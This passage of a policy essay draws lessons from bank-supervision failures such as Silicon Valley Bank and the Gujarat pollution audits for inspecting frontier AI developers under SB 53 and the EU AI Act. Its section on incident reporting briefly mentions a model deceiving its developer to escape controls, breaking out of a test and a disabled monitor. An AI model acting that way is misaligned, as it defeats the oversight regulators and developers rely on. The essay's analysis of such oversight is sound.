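| August 2022 | Lowered the governance rating to "Deficient-1" and began planning an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk and planned another downgrade |
| March 10, 2023 | Had 31 findings still open, the downgrade unfinished and the enforcement agreement in draft |

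The review gives better evidence than Enron's that success reduced scrutiny, because it records the supervisors' reasons. By May 2021 they had found enough to justify a lower rating for management. They kept the rating at "Satisfactory" because the bank was performing well financially and its weaknesses had not yet caused losses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company). They also examined the bank's liquidity only briefly, often with one person covering several subjects, because they had rated it "Strong". A larger team examined liquidity thoroughly in late 2021 and found basic faults.

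The new team hesitated to contradict a "Satisfactory" rating that was only a few months old, and took nine more months to gather evidence and issue the downgrade. Staff told the Federal Reserve reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to prove more before acting, although no formal policy required it. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement over its technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not support it.

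Supervisors were also stretched. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. Staff per dollar of assets therefore fell by about 29%, though inflation accounts for some of that. Supervisors' hours on Silicon Valley Bank fell between 2017 and 2019, while the bank was growing rapidly.

The bank meanwhile improved its figures without reducing its risks. In August 2022 its own stress test showed it would be about $18 billion short of cash in a 30-day crisis. In October its managers changed two of the test's assumptions, which cut the cash it appeared to need by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes but planned to assess them in a review the following year.

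Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) blames poor prioritisation more than timidity. It argues that examiners issued many orders to fix problems but did not rank them by importance or focus them on the risks that caused the bank to fail. The list of open findings supports this, since only seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest rates, while at least a dozen concerned technology and data security. More inspection of the same kind might have produced more findings without preventing the collapse.

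Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, had taken charge of supervision in July 2022, so he was mostly criticising his predecessor's policies. But in a separate report, the Federal Reserve's inspector general also found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). The pandemic contributed too, because the Federal Reserve paused many examinations in 2020.

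### AI at the end of 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The government had raised its first estimate partly because companies were investing heavily in AI. If the government slowed the industry now, it would risk slowing the economy too.

On November 19, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Eleven days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to win support for common rules on oversight and incident reporting. An international agreement would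 make it harder for companies to play one country off against another. But Burnham also indicated that the agreement should come before a dedicated British law, which gives Britain a reason to delay its own legislation.

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish their safety rules, report serious incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But the law does not set up regular inspections, so officials mostly see what companies choose to write down.

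The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand documents, and it can test a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a large-scale risk.

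In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act that had not yet taken effect. Rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and rules on AI built into products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to August 2028. In 2018 Coffee thought Europe's divided politics protected its laws from this kind of retreat, but he also warned that the European cycle might just be slower.

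### Rules that tighten by themselves

If regulators relax because of the public mood, one remedy is to set rules in advance that do not depend on that mood. Banking has two well-known examples.

The countercyclical capital buffer makes banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. The international guideline bases the buffer on how far a country's private debt, as a share of its economy, is above its long-term trend. The buffer is zero up to two percentage points above the trend, then rises in a straight line to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at ten points. At six points, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra £1.25 billion of capital.

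The guideline is only advisory, and national authorities set the buffer. The Federal Reserve kept its buffer at zero throughout Silicon Valley Bank's growth.

Prompt corrective action gives regulators less discretion. Congress created it in 1991, after regulators had let insolvent mortgage lenders known as savings and loans stay open for years. A bank whose capital falls below set levels must limit its growth and submit a recovery plan. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally close it within 90 days.

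Such a rule can fail when the number that triggers it doesn't reflect the actual risk. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered prompt corrective action, because accounting rules let it leave most of the losses on its bonds out of its capital figures. Thresholds also go out of date. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but a more efficient developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model with fewer.

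A trigger based on growth would be harder to avoid. If the Federal Reserve had required a full examination every time a bank's assets grew by half, Silicon Valley Bank would have triggered two by the end of 2021, the first at about $107 billion. An AI regulator could set similar triggers based on how many users a system has or how many tasks it performs without human approval.

### When the examiners left

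An event in the 1980s shows what happens when inspection stops but the rules stay the same. Regional offices supervised savings and loans in the United States at the time. In 1983 the government ordered the office in Little Rock, Arkansas, to move to Dallas, and most of its supervisors quit rather than relocate.

According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left, and the remaining 11 were mostly junior administrators. Two field agents had to watch almost 500 institutions. The office was slow to hire replacements, and in 1986 Washington sent in 250 staff from other regions for six weeks of intensive examinations.

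The institutions did not cause the move, so comparing them with similar ones elsewhere comes close to an experiment. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the affected institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They also became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent institutions. An earlier version of the study reports that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived.

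The region included Texas, where the economy suffered badly when oil prices fell in 1986, but that slump probably doesn't explain these patterns. Kandrac and Schlusche found none of them at otherwise similar institutions that answered to a different supervisor, and a regional slump should have affected those institutions too.

This is the best available evidence that inspection itself restrains risk, but it comes from a near-total collapse of supervision, so it is little help in deciding whether a regulator with 100 inspectors needs 120. Savings and loans also had unusually strong incentives to gamble, because many were nearly insolvent and the government insured their deposits. AI companies have different incentives, though they too can take risks whose harms fall on others.

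### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Inspectors who visit can still write false reports. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so the auditor had a reason to please it.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 factories and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

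- The researchers assigned each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee.
- Other staff repeated some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

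Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, which even an honest auditor may not know how to do. But an AI developer that picks and pays its own assessors creates the same basic conflict of interest, and a regulator could remove it by charging developers a fee and assigning the assessors itself.

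More inspections do not always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, describes an experiment in which Gujarat's regulator more than doubled its inspections of randomly chosen factories. Compliance improved only slightly, because inspectors who could choose where to go had already concentrated on the worst polluters, so the extra visits went mostly to factories with smaller problems.

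An AI regulator could therefore let inspectors choose most of the companies they visit and pick the rest at random. The random visits would show how often companies that nobody suspects have faults, as Michigan's review of unappealed cases revealed the true error rate there. They would also keep a popular company from going years without an inspection.

Inspections deter companies only if the penalties are large enough. Suppose a company saves $2 million a year by skipping a safety test that the law requires. It has a 20% chance of being inspected each year, and inspectors would notice the missing test 60% of the time, so its chance of being caught is 12% a year. If the fine is $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California, the company can expect to pay an average of $120,000 a year, far less than it saves. The fine would have to be about $17 million to cancel out the saving. The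 European maximum for a company with a turnover of $10 billion is $300 million, which is more than enough if the Commission is willing to impose it.

### Reports from inside the company

Even a well-staffed regulator will rarely be present when something goes wrong, so it depends on reports from people who are. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

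Under the law, losing control of a model is an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the event shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks out of a test and harms nobody may not count, so the regulator could fail to hear about near misses that would have warned it.

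Aviation encourages people to report near misses by making it safe to do so. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an accidental violation. An AI regulator could offer similar terms to companies that report an AI system's escape or a disabled safeguard within a few days, and keep its heaviest penalties for companies that hide such incidents.

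Some companies will hide incidents anyway, so employees need protection too. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities about a serious danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for warnings. These developers must show the reports to their officers and directors at least every three months, which would make it hard for directors who read them to claim ignorance later.

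But the anti-retaliation rules protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a disabled monitor would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the European Union, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began on August 2, 2026.

Even if a whistleblower is protected, somebody still has to investigate the warning properly, and Danske Bank failed to do this. A regulator could make a proper investigation more likely by receiving reports directly and asking the company for the original documents.

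### Money that does not depend on the mood

In a boom, politicians can easily underfund agencies that depend on them for annual budgets. The usual remedy is to fund agencies through fees on the industry, but secure funding doesn't guarantee that they will hire more supervisors. The FSA was funded by fees from the firms it regulated, and the Federal Reserve funds itself from its own income. Both could afford more supervisors but decided not to hire them.

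A stronger version would tie staffing to the size of the industry. If the Federal Reserve's supervision staff had grown in line with bank assets from 2016, it would have been about 41% larger by 2022. Assets are a crude measure, because a bank twice as large does not need twice as many examiners. But a fixed formula would force leaders who wanted fewer staff to defend the cut openly.

Coffee proposed a separate watchdog, funded by industry fees, to defend financial rules after the public has lost interest. The president would appoint the first members, who would then choose their own successors. Regulators would have to show the watchdog any change to the rules and hear its criticism in public, and it might be able to delay a change for up to a year. Coffee hoped the watchdog's prestige would balance the pressure from lobbyists.

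A body that picks its own members would probably help most against quiet lobbying over technical details. It would help less against a popular government that openly wanted deregulation, because Congress could abolish the body. It might also keep defending rules that no longer made sense.

### Would heavier inspection slow useful AI?

Inspection can do harm by delaying something valuable. Suppose an AI system for diagnosing disease would bring benefits worth $50 million a week, and an inspection before release takes four weeks. The delay costs $200 million. If the system has a 1% chance of a fault that would cause $10 billion of harm, and inspectors would find it 60% of the time, the inspection averts an expected loss of only $60 million. The inspection would be worth the delay only if the chance of a fault were above about 3.3%.

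This is a good argument against long reviews before every release, but a weaker one against inspecting systems already in use. Those systems can keep running during an inspection, just as banks stay open while examiners work. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, which offers the closest evidence, found that banks that received more supervision grew no more slowly than others and suffered less in industry downturns. But banking changes more slowly than AI, and bank examiners have had much longer to learn what to look for.

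Companies may also move work to places where nobody inspects it. Some American banks avoided Dodd-Frank's rules by trading through foreign subsidiaries. An AI developer could train a model abroad, but it would still want to sell to customers in California and Europe, which gives regulators there some power over it.

The worry about small companies is more serious because an inspection doesn't cost proportionally less for a smaller company. If preparing for one takes $2 million of staff time, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year and 10% for one earning $20 million. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led to a requirement that auditors examine companies' internal controls, which proved too expensive for many small companies. Large AI companies could welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

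SB 53 deals with this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a single threshold creates what Federal Reserve staff called a "cliff effect". Silicon Valley Bank moved abruptly from light supervision to heavy when it passed $100 billion of assets. Fed staff had no plan for the transfer, and they had not increased their scrutiny as the bank approached the threshold, partly because senior officials worried about imposing large-bank standards too early. A regulator could avoid this by adding duties gradually as a company grows, and by basing them on the danger of its models as well as its revenue.

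Coffee argues that excessive rules usually get fixed quickly, because the companies they hurt have a strong reason to complain. Regulators relaxed the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement for smaller companies within a few years, and in 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed ones. Rules that are too weak attract few complaints until something collapses. This is a reason to start with slightly too much inspection rather than too little.

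After the South Sea Bubble, the British Parliament banned new joint-stock companies that lacked official approval, and the ban lasted about a century. To avoid repeating that mistake, lawmakers could review AI inspection rules on fixed dates, using records of what inspectors found and what the inspections cost. The law itself should set the dates, so that the timing of a review doesn't depend on a boom or a scandal.
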